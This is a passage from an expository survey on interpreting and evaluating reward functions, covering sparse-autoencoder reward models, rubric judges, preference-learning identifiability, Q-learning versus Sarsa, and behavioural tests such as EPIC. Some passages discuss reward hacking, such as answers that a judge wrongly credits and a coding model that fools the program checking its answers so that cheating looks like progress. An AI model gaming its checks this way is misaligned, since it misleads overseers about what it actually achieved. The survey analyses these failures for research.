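A different approach looks for parts inside the neural network. When a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and individual numbers rarely correspond to anything people recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, again called a feature, will respond to a single idea.

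Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used these features to build a reward model called SARM. They first trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taking only the last token of each sentence in the hope of capturing its overall meaning. They then threw away the model's later layers and put a single linear formula on top of the features:

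r(x, y) = Σ_i z_i w_i,

where z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its weight. Finally, they froze the part of the autoencoder that produces the features, and trained the weights and the model's earlier layers on about 80,000 preference pairs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

In the last step, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, names each feature by reading passages that activate it and describing what they have in common. A feature labeled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one labeled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. The researchers also multiplied the weight of the feature most closely linked to safe answers by a constant. This raised the rewards for good answers to safety questions and barely changed other rewards.

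The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The best conventional model that Zhang and colleagues compared it with scored 72.5, and Xie and colleagues list a newer one at 86.50. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the features contribute something useful to the reward, whether or not their names describe them well.

### Whether the parts meet Lipton's definition

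The hardest part of Lipton's definition to meet here is that the inputs themselves must be interpretable, because the inputs to these formulas are the outputs of large neural networks:

| | Rubric with a weighted sum | Auto-Rubric | SARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the parts | Written in advance | Learned from comparisons | Guessed after training |
| Weights | Visible | None | Visible |
| How the parts combine | Addition | Inside the judge | Addition |
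| How each part gets its score | Inside the judge | Inside the judge | Inside the language model |

The bottom row is opaque in all three cases. A person can read "asks for the patient's location" and see that it has a weight of 0.7, but the reward depends on how the judge applies those words.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found a judge misapplying almost exactly this criterion. A patient had asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varied by region. The model said that guidelines differ between regions but didn't ask where the patient lived, and the judge still passed the answer.

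To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a stronger model delete everything that satisfied it but keep the general remarks. The judge GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of the cases where it had credited the original, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 per cent. When the editing model removed the general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. The required content therefore did affect the verdicts, but much less than a reader of the criterion would expect.

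Both of those judges are small, cheap models, and better ones make fewer mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges, one criterion at a time, with the majority vote of three leading models. On medical prompts, agreement ranged from 61.9 per cent for the weakest judge to 92.6 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used for training, agreed 82.9 per cent of the time on medicine and 75.8 per cent on science. If mistakes were independent, even a judge with 93 per cent accuracy would get every item of a ten-item rubric right only about half the time.

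The mistakes had recognisable patterns. Judges passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. Fan and Yoon try to prevent such errors by having the judge score, for every criterion, whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three scores counts. This gives a reader more named parts to inspect, but a language model still produces each score.

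SARM's labels are less certain than rubric items, since nobody chose them in advance. One of the passages that activated the feature labeled "ethical considerations" was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." This has little to do with ethics, so the feature might respond to courteous endings as much as to moral content.

People and language models tend to agree when they judge such features. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked both to rate how relevant 500 features were to safety, and the ratings were identical for over 80 per cent. But both saw the same example passages, so they could agree on a plausible but wrong interpretation.

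*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how that can happen. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and a small group of its features separated the two sets cleanly. They concluded that these features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, so the natural label, "good reasoning", would have been misleading. A final answer appeared in a box in 99 per cent of the high-reward texts and 69 per cent of the others, and a simple classifier using only the words could also tell the sets apart fairly well.

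Sparse autoencoders used to study an existing reward model also don't reproduce its activations perfectly, so some of the variation in reward remains unexplained even with every feature included, as *reward-lens* (2026) notes. SARM avoids this because it computes the reward from the features alone. Their contributions add up exactly to the reward, but what the features mean is still in doubt.

Defenders of decomposability can reasonably reply that a doctor can use the blood-pressure test in Lipton's example without knowing how the pressure gauge works. Perhaps a judge model is also an instrument, and people only need to check that its readings are accurate. In the system that Masters and colleagues built, some criteria don't need a judge because simple programs can check the formatting or count the citations.

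Giving each part of the reward a meaning works fairly well for explaining a score that an answer has already received. A person can look at the item, the verdict and the answer, and see whether they match. Predicting which answers training will encourage is harder, because training rewards answers according to the judge's verdicts rather than the wording of the criterion. It therefore also encourages answers that the judge wrongly passes. Someone who reads only the rubric can predict what an honest attempt to satisfy it would look like, but may miss easier answers that earn the same credit.

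## The view that the learning procedure should be understood

People who hold a third view would rather understand the procedure that produces the reward than the reward itself, because a proof about the procedure covers every reward it will produce, including those nobody has inspected. An inspection of the reward has to be repeated whenever the reward changes. If a company retrains its reward model every month, last month's inspection of 60 criteria or 65,536 features may no longer apply. Lipton called understanding the procedure algorithmic transparency, and Mohan and colleagues give measuring convergence properties as an example in reinforcement learning.

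For reward functions, the standard applies separately to the procedure that learns the reward and the procedure that trains the policy. The argument for understanding policy training is that a trained agent will meet situations nobody thought to test, and a proof that training finds the optimal policy covers those too.

A reward function can be readable even if the procedure that learned it is not well understood. Reward trees are easy to read, for example, but the algorithm that grows them chooses one split at a time and can miss a better tree.

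### Learning a linear reward from preferences

The best-understood way to learn a reward from preferences combines the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear reward, w·φ. If answers i and j have features φ_i and φ_j, the chance that a person prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = σ(w·(φ_i − φ_j)).

For each comparison k in the data, let d_k be the winner's features minus the loser's. Training looks for the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the log-likelihood

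L(w) = Σ_k log σ(w·d_k).

The shape of this function follows in three steps:

1. The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which gets smaller as x grows. The curve therefore bends downwards everywhere.
2. Each x here is w·d_k, which changes at a constant rate as w moves in a straight line. Each term of the sum therefore bends downwards or stays straight in every direction.
3. A sum of such terms has the same property, so L is concave.

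A concave function has no false summits. A procedure that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak, wherever it starts.

There may still be no single best w, because several weightings may fit equally well or ever-larger weights may keep improving the fit. Suppose that in each of four comparisons, one answer is one unit more accurate than the other, and the more accurate answer wins three times. The best weight is log 3, or about 1.10, because σ(1.10) = 0.75. If the more accurate answer wins all four times, a larger weight always fits better, so no finite weight is best. If it wins three times but is also one unit longer every time, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. A weight of 1.10 on accuracy and 0 on length then fits as well as 0 on accuracy and 1.10 on length, which would reward padding.

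Both problems disappear when every nonzero change to the weights reduces the winner's advantage in at least one comparison. In symbols, for every nonzero v, some d_k has v·d_k < 0. There is then exactly one finite solution. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the version that Ford proved in 1957 for items that each have their own score, with the scores fixed to add up to zero. It requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. When the data don't meet the condition, developers can add a small penalty on large weights, which always produces a single solution.

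In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that with d features and n comparisons, the error in the learned weights has an upper limit roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. But their measure of error puts more emphasis on the differences that the comparisons covered. If no two answers in the data differed in politeness, the result doesn't show that the weight on politeness is accurate.

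### The missing constant

Some kinds of comparison can't reveal certain facts about the reward, however many comparisons people make. Suppose people compare recorded runs of exactly H steps, and their choices depend on the sum of the rewards in each run. Adding a constant c to every reward raises both sums by cH, so the difference between the sums doesn't change, and neither do the predicted choices. The constant also cancels with discounting, because both returns rise by c(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)). Runs of different lengths would reveal the constant, because if one run has 12 steps and the other has 10, the undiscounted difference changes by 2c.

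Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is optimal when an agent can end its own episode. The three-cell robot shuttles forever because that returns 10.53, compared with 10 for going straight to C. If a designer subtracts 0.1 from every reward, shuttling returns 9.53 and going straight to C returns 9.9, so going straight to C becomes optimal.

Statisticians usually settle this by convention, for example by making the scores add up to zero. That is harmless for ranking tennis players, but it would change the robot's rewards for entering A, B and C from 2, 0 and 10 to −2, −4 and 6, and the optimal robot would then go straight to C. Comparisons between paths of equal length can't distinguish this reward from the original.

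### What else the data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined even when there is an infinite amount of it. Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but no further. The size of that set depends on the kind of data:

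| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete runs | Some potential-based shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
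| Bradley–Terry comparisons of pieces of runs, of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

(Potential-based shaping is a kind of added reward that never changes the optimal policy.)

Demonstrations of optimal behaviour are consistent with many reward functions. Someone who watches the three-cell robot shuttle for ever, and knows that entering B earns nothing, can infer only that the reward at A is at least 0.19 times the reward at C. Rewards of 2 at A and 10 at C fit, as do rewards of 100 at A and 1 at C.

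A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who prefers one answer 88 per cent of the time reveals that the gap in reward is about 2, whereas a judge who always picks the better answer reveals only which one is better. That can be too little information to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose a judge who never errs ranks three outcomes whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of the best or the worst outcome is worth 1.5, so the agent should prefer it to a certain 1. If the best outcome were worth only 1.5, the gamble would be worth 0.75 and the agent should refuse it, but the judge's ranking would be the same. The advantage of the judge who makes mistakes depends heavily on people making them in exactly the way the formula assumes.

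Most of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, because all the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour there. Skalse and colleagues list noiseless comparisons as an exception, for the reason the gamble illustrates.

Using the learned reward in a new environment is more dangerous. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 11 for left and −9 for right has the same average, so it produces the same policy, and demonstrations can't rule it out. If the action leads left 60 per cent of the time in the new environment, this learned reward averages 3, and at 40 per cent it averages −1. Skalse and colleagues proved that the candidate rewards' averages can differ by any amount wherever the probabilities have changed. Their proof requires a reward that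 depends on the next state, as R(s, a, s′) does.

Comparisons of recorded runs avoid this problem, since the judge sees which result occurred. But a new environment may let the agent reach states it couldn't reach before, and comparisons of complete runs don't constrain the rewards in those states.

These results support the view that the learning procedure should be understood. A designer can use them to learn before training what the data will not determine. Inspecting one learned reward would not reveal that other rewards fit the data equally well.

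### What neural networks take away

A neural reward model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces w·φ with the output of a network. The log-likelihood is still concave in the rewards, but not in the network's parameters. Concavity therefore no longer rules out local maxima below the global one, and two training runs with different random starting points may produce different rewards.

Some theoretical guarantees remain. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward approaches the true one up to an added constant. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove an error bound that can also apply to neural networks. However, their bound is for the network that fits the comparisons best, and nobody can guarantee finding that network.

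One compromise is to freeze a language model and train only a linear formula on its internal features, which makes the problem concave again. Pukdee and colleagues did this with a Llama 3.1 model, training one reward on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and testing all four on the same questions. The rewards trained on two safety-focused datasets were 74.0 and 74.8 per cent accurate. The reward trained on a more general dataset reached 78.4 per cent, and the one trained on the dataset that supplied the test questions reached 82.2 per cent. The procedure and the features were the same each time, so understanding them would not have been enough to predict the reward's accuracy.

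### Converging reliably to the wrong reward

One objection is that a procedure can converge every time to a reward nobody wants. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry solution gives all three answers the same score. That solution is unique and easy to find, but it implies that people are indifferent between the answers, even though every person prefers some to others.

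Pukdee and colleagues proved that when preferences don't fit the formula, training finds the closest set of preferences that does. Pairs that appear more often in the data count more in measuring closeness, so developers can change the reward by collecting different pairs, even if nobody's preferences change.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two artificial sets of preferences, one that fitted the formula and one that didn't, designed to have the same best-fitting reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the set that fitted and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the set that didn't, so training converged about equally well in both. But with the most data, the learned reward's predictions of the choices were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the set that didn't fit, compared with 2.8 for the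 set that did. They suggest watching for this problem in datasets where someone made the better answer by editing the worse one.

The proofs also don't depend on whether the preferences are good. If most people in the sample like flattery, the procedure will converge to a reward for flattery, and collecting more data from the same people will only make the estimate more precise.

Even a sound estimate of the reward can lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a task with four actions in which the estimated reward converges by their measure, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons. This happens because actions that rarely appear in the data have unreliable scores, and picking the maximum favours scores that are too high by accident.

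Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to score each policy by the lowest value still plausible given the data. The shortfall then shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Chatbot training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which they think works for a similar reason. Even with a guarantee for the first procedure and a perfect optimiser for the second, there may therefore be no guarantee for the agent.

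### Two routes past a cliff

The second procedure can change behaviour even when a person wrote the reward by hand and everyone understands it. The standard example comes from *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. An agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* gives the grid 4 rows and 12 columns. The ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step earns −1, while stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted.

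The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down again. It takes 13 steps and returns −13, while a route along the top row takes 17 steps and returns −17. Anyone can see that the edge route is optimal by counting the steps.

Sutton and Barto trained agents with two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimated Q-values, and both usually take the action with the highest estimate. One time in ten they pick an action at random, so that they keep exploring. After each step, they move the old estimate Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

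- Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa's target is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones.

Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent never explored again, so it learns the route along the edge. Sarsa learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid because its estimates include the reward lost to future random moves.

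The random moves are dangerous beside a cliff. With four directions to choose from, an agent on the edge has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off at each cell. Over ten cells, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. In Sutton and Barto's graph of the rewards collected during training, Sarsa settles at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning at roughly −50. Q-learning scores worse even though it has found the better policy, because the agent keeps exploring while it follows that policy.

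Someone who knew only the reward would predict the edge route for both agents, but could predict the difference if they also understood the algorithms. This is good evidence for the standard. The prediction is also supported by a proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of the updates shrinks suitably. Sutton and Barto add that if the exploration rate gradually falls, both algorithms end up with the optimal policy.

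How much an agent explores can therefore decide what it does. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the learned values of two moves from the same state in another small task:

| Algorithm | Go right | Go up | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |
| Sarsa, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
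| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |

Going up leads to a place where random moves are dangerous, so it is worthwhile only if the agent makes few of them. The reward is the same in all three rows. Q-learning's values don't depend on the exploration rate, which makes its final policy easier to predict, but an agent that keeps exploring after training would be safer with Sarsa.

### Predicting large training runs

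These proofs cover agents that store a separate number for every state and action. A language model can't do that, since it will never see most possible prompts. Researchers have instead looked for patterns in the results of large training runs.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate, the share of test problems it gets right, as the amount of computation grows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula as

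R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the computation used, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At C_mid the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For example, if a model starts at 20 per cent and its ceiling is 60 per cent, its pass rate will be 40 per cent when C reaches C_mid. If B is 1, tripling the computation from there raises the pass rate to 50 per cent.

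The 2025 paper generally leaves out the first 1,500 hours of processor time when fitting the curve, so developers have to start a large run before they can predict the rest of it. The 2026 paper adds that the curve usually flattens at the top only after more computation than most projects have available. Before that point, a simpler formula also works, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. Both formulas fitted the observed results very closely. Their extrapolations were reliable up to twice the computation for mathematics and for average scores, but less consistent for coding and planning, where training was noisier.

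This is useful for deciding whether a longer run is worth the money, but it is much weaker than the guarantee for Q-learning. The curves summarise past runs but don't prove that the next one will follow them. They also predict scores rather than behaviour. The 2025 paper measures pass rates on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit there is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

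A pass rate of 60 per cent also doesn't show how the model passed. If a coding model learns to fool the program that checks its answers, and the same program marks the test, the cheating will look like progress on the curve. To tell cheating from real progress, somebody has to look at what the model did.

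## The view that a reward should be judged by the behaviour it produces

People who judge a reward by behaviour care about it only as far as it helps them know what the agent will do. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will stop for a child. A driving examiner answers a similar question about a learner by watching the learner drive. On this view, someone understands a reward if they can tell what it will lead the agent to do, whether the reward is a tree, a rubric or a neural network. People should therefore learn about rewards from examples of behaviour and be tested on examples too.

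The best argument for judging a reward by the behaviour it produces is that its form can be misleading. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe a robot that trades off the length of its path against jerky movement. The user's true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so estimates of 0.4 and 0.6, or of 0.6 and 0.4, are equally close to the truth. But in one navigation task the user loses 0.08 in reward with the first estimate and 0.52 with the second. They prove that unless the proportions between the weights are exactly right, being close to the true weights does not limit the loss.

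Rewards that look different can also lead to the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent moving along a line. One function gives the agent reward only for being near the centre, while another adds a term at every step for the change in its distance from the centre. Both have the same optimal policies.

### Teaching with features or with behaviour

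Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide explanations of a reward into those that describe its features and those that describe the resulting policy. There are three kinds of each, shown here for an imaginary delivery robot:

| Explains through | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | All the weights | A list of 12 features with their weights |
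| Features | A subset | Only the three features that matter most |
| Features | An abstraction | "Safety counts for more than speed" |
| Policy | Demonstrations | A recording of the best route |
| Policy | A summary | What the robot does at a few important junctions |
| Policy | Factored policies | Its behaviour split into simpler pieces |

A list of reward weights is compact and still applies when the robot moves to another building. But Sanneman and Shah warn that people may know the weights and still fail to turn them into a plan. A demonstration shows them the plan directly, though it covers only one route.

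### Four tests of understanding

People who feel that they understand a reward may be wrong. *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning* therefore asks researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation instead of how confident they feel. Sanneman and Shah propose four tests:

- **Free response:** the person describes the reward in their own words.
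- **Feature selection:** the person picks out the features that count and ranks them by importance.
- **Choosing between trajectories:** the person says which of two courses of action earns more.
- **Best demonstration:** the person produces the course of action that they think earns the most.

For feature selection, they score both the chosen features and the pairwise rankings by intersection over union:

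score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|,

where H is the set of the person's answers and R is the set of correct ones. Suppose the correct order is safety, speed, comfort, and someone swaps the last two. They get two of the three pairwise rankings right. The two sets contain four different rankings between them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

The score for the best demonstration is 1 minus the normalised regret. Regret is the return that the person's demonstration loses compared with the best possible one. Dividing it by the gap between the best and worst possible returns gives

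score = 1 − (G_best − G_person)/(G_best − G_worst).

The three-cell robot shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose someone knows that an exit is worth 10 and a checkpoint visit is worth 2. They rank the two features correctly and score 1. When asked for the best demonstration, they send the robot straight to C, for a return of 10. Endless shuttling returns 10.53 and every other course falls in between, so their demonstration has the lowest return and scores 0.

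That score exaggerates the loss in return, since the two returns are close. But the demonstration is completely wrong as a prediction of what an optimal robot would do. Real scores seem to separate in a similar way. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) found that people's results reflected two components, knowledge of the features and knowledge of the policy.

### A driving test for robots

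These tests check whether a person understands a robot's reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead have a person test the robot. She has a reward in mind and wants to find out, with as few questions as possible, whether the robot's behaviour is optimal under her reward. The robot's reward weights may differ from hers as long as they lead to such behaviour.

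The method assumes that the robot always takes the best action for some linear reward, w′·φ, and that its features are the same as the examiner's. It works as follows:

1. The examiner finds the optimal policy for her own reward.
2. In each state, she compares an optimal action with a worse one. For both actions, she adds up the discounted features the robot would collect by taking that action once and then following her policy. Subtracting the worse action's totals from the optimal action's totals gives a list of differences, d.
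3. She checks that w′·d is greater than 0 for every such comparison. If it is, everything that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for her.
4. She drops any check that the others make redundant.

Suppose the examiner wants the three-cell robot to value an exit at 10 and a checkpoint visit at 1. Her optimal policy is to go straight to C. Moving right from B collects one exit. Moving left and then following her policy collects one checkpoint visit and an exit discounted to 0.81. Subtracting the second result from the first gives −1 for checkpoints and 0.19 for exits, so the robot passes if 0.19 times its exit weight is greater than its checkpoint weight. A robot with an exit weight of 10 and a checkpoint weight of 2 fails, because 1.9 is less than 2.

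For any robot with these two features, the examiner only needs to ask whether the robot would rather go straight to C or visit A once first. She doesn't need to see the weights.

Larger tasks can also have short tests. Brown and colleagues needed two questions for a simulated island with a goal, dry ground and water. In a driving simulator, where a program acted as the examiner, one six-question test classified every reward in the evaluation correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate.

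Questions about preferences are more informative here than questions about actions. If the examiner can only ask which action the robot would take in a given state, no set of correct answers can prove that the robot is aligned, because a policy that chooses partly at random might act differently the next time.

### Pairs of trajectories as explanations

Someone who doesn't have a reward in mind can still learn from comparisons. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert (2024) take a stretch of an agent's behaviour and generate an alternative that starts from the same state. The user sees both, along with the average reward for each. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

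One pair can be consistent with many guesses, so the choice of pairs matters. An algorithm searches for alternatives that have a very different reward but are otherwise similar to the original. It also selects for pairs that are short, realistic and unlike earlier pairs, and that begin where the agent's choice of action matters.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a learned reward for rescuing people from a burning building. They trained a neural network on 800 pairs, as a stand-in for a person, and had it predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. The test had no human participants, and a person would probably not want to study 800 pairs. The method explains what a given trajectory earns, so the user must still work out which trajectory the agent will choose.

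### Bad rewards and bad training

The most direct way to judge a reward by behaviour is to train an agent on it and watch what it does, but bad behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, add that training a new agent for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, especially with large language models.

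Defenders can reply that someone deciding whether to use this agent doesn't need to know why it failed. The objection matters more to the person who has to fix the agent, and to anyone who plans to train another one on the same reward.

Gleave and colleagues avoid training altogether by measuring the distance between two reward functions. Their measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), takes three steps:

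1. Remove differences that come from potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ gives each state a number. To do this, replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If Φ(s) rises by 1, R(s, a, s′) falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts. The two changes cancel.
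2. Collect a sample of steps and calculate the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted rewards across the sample.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The distance between the two rewards on the line is approximately zero, as it should be. Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct. The limit holds even in a new environment, provided the sample covers the steps that optimal agents would take there.

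The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, though. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the EPIC distance, even in tasks like the three-cell robot's, where subtracting 4 from each reward changes the optimal policy.

The limit also grows with the size of the rewards. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 when a coin lands heads and −1,000 when it lands tails, but one adds 1 for pressing a button and the other subtracts 1. The coin's contribution averages to zero whatever the agent does, so only the button affects its choices. The rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but one leads the agent to press the button and the other leads it not to. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC can rule out such cases.

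### Finding something to compare with

A more practical problem with EPIC is that it measures the distance between two rewards, so a small distance is reassuring only if one of them is known to be right. Researchers have such a reference in benchmarks, where they wrote the true reward themselves, but elsewhere they are usually learning a reward because nobody could write one down. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward learned from a larger dataset as the reference, or comparing many learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agrees. But rewards learned from similar data could share a mistake.

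A reward can also be judged against a person's ranking of trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well that ranking matches the one implied by the reward. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four trajectories make six pairs, so one disagreement gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people who designed rewards using this score produced more successful agents and reported a 30 per cent lower workload.

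A seriously faulty reward can still get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues took a task in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and added a large bonus for visiting an irrelevant square. The faulty reward got a coefficient of 1, the same as the true reward, because it still ranked the good demonstrations above the mediocre ones. Their own measure generates a series of policies that gradually improve from mediocre to good, and tests whether the reward ranks them in that order. The true reward scored 0.98 and the faulty one 0.48. Wang and colleagues caution that even a high score on their measure applies only to the kinds of trajectories in the data.

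### Situations nobody tried

Every behavioural test is limited to the conditions in which it is run. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is available. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's worst option. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found a similar problem with a robot. When they moved its goal, the reward estimate that had caused the user a loss of 0.52 caused none, while the one that had looked better caused a loss of 0.17.

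Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, called Mirage, to fool their own measure. In a maze where the agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal, Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere but pays more near one out-of-the-way spot than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards depended heavily on who collected the sample of steps:

| Source of the steps | EPIC distance from the true reward |
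|---|---|
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| An agent moving at random | 0.017 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert had no reason to visit the spot, and the random agent rarely got round the wall, but the mixture got round the wall and visited the spot. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

An examiner can instead choose tests for how much they reveal, even if the situations rarely come up. Blocking the way to A, for example, is enough to expose the agent that prefers C to B. Brown and colleagues compared several ways of choosing states in which to question a robot. Picking states where a wrong action would matter most produced many redundant questions, while picking trajectories that together narrow down the robot's possible rewards gave nearly perfect accuracy with fewer questions. Brown and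 colleagues also proved that an ideal examiner, who can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it, needs only two environments to check its behaviour in every environment with the same states and reward.

Real examiners can't build every environment they might want, and they may not think of the one that matters. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a car that learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own. A reward for stopping when either a pedestrian or a dog is present fits the data, but so does a reward for stopping only when both are present, and a car trained on the second might hit a stray dog.

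Their method, REVEALE, has the tester pick a familiar situation and ask the agent to explain its reward there. Their later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), gives a sample explanation for a person with a dog, which assigns 0.5 to the combination, 0.25 to the pedestrian and only 0.15 to the dog. The tester can see that the dog counts for too little, even without having thought of stray dogs. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent offers another based on a different reward that fits the data. The tester says which is better, and the agent updates its reward.

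Giving feedback on explanations goes beyond judging behaviour, because the tester has to understand the features. It worked well in a simulation of the dog problem, where the best possible average return was −2.00. Agents that learned only from ranked trajectories averaged −4.19, and feedback on explanations raised this to −2.01. But the average fell to −15.6 when the explanations showed the size of each feature's effect on the reward but not whether the effect was positive or negative.

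## Does knowing the reward settle what the agent will do?

A person who knows the exact reward for every possible step may still be unable to predict what the agent will do, because its behaviour also depends on the rest of the task and on how training went. Such predictions would be useful because nobody can test an agent in every situation.

### One reward, different behaviour

Each row below keeps the three-cell robot's reward of 2 for entering A and 10 for entering C. The first row is the original task, with a discount factor of 0.9, and each of the others changes one thing:

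| Change to the task | Return from shuttling | Return from going straight to C | Optimal choice from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.53 | 10.00 | Shuttle |
| Discount factor of 0.89 | 9.62 | 10.00 | Leave |
| One empty cell between A and B | 9.47 | 10.00 | Leave |
| A 1 per cent chance of breaking down on each move | 9.61 | 9.90 | Leave |

With the lower discount factor, later visits to A count for less, so shuttling returns 2/(1 − 0.89²) = 9.62. The empty cell delays the first visit to A by one step. The robot can then shuttle between A and the empty cell, earning 2 on every second step as before, so the return is 0.9 × 10.53 = 9.47. A robot that breaks down earns nothing more, so the risk of breakdown lowers the return from shuttling more than the return from leaving, because shuttling depends on surviving many moves.

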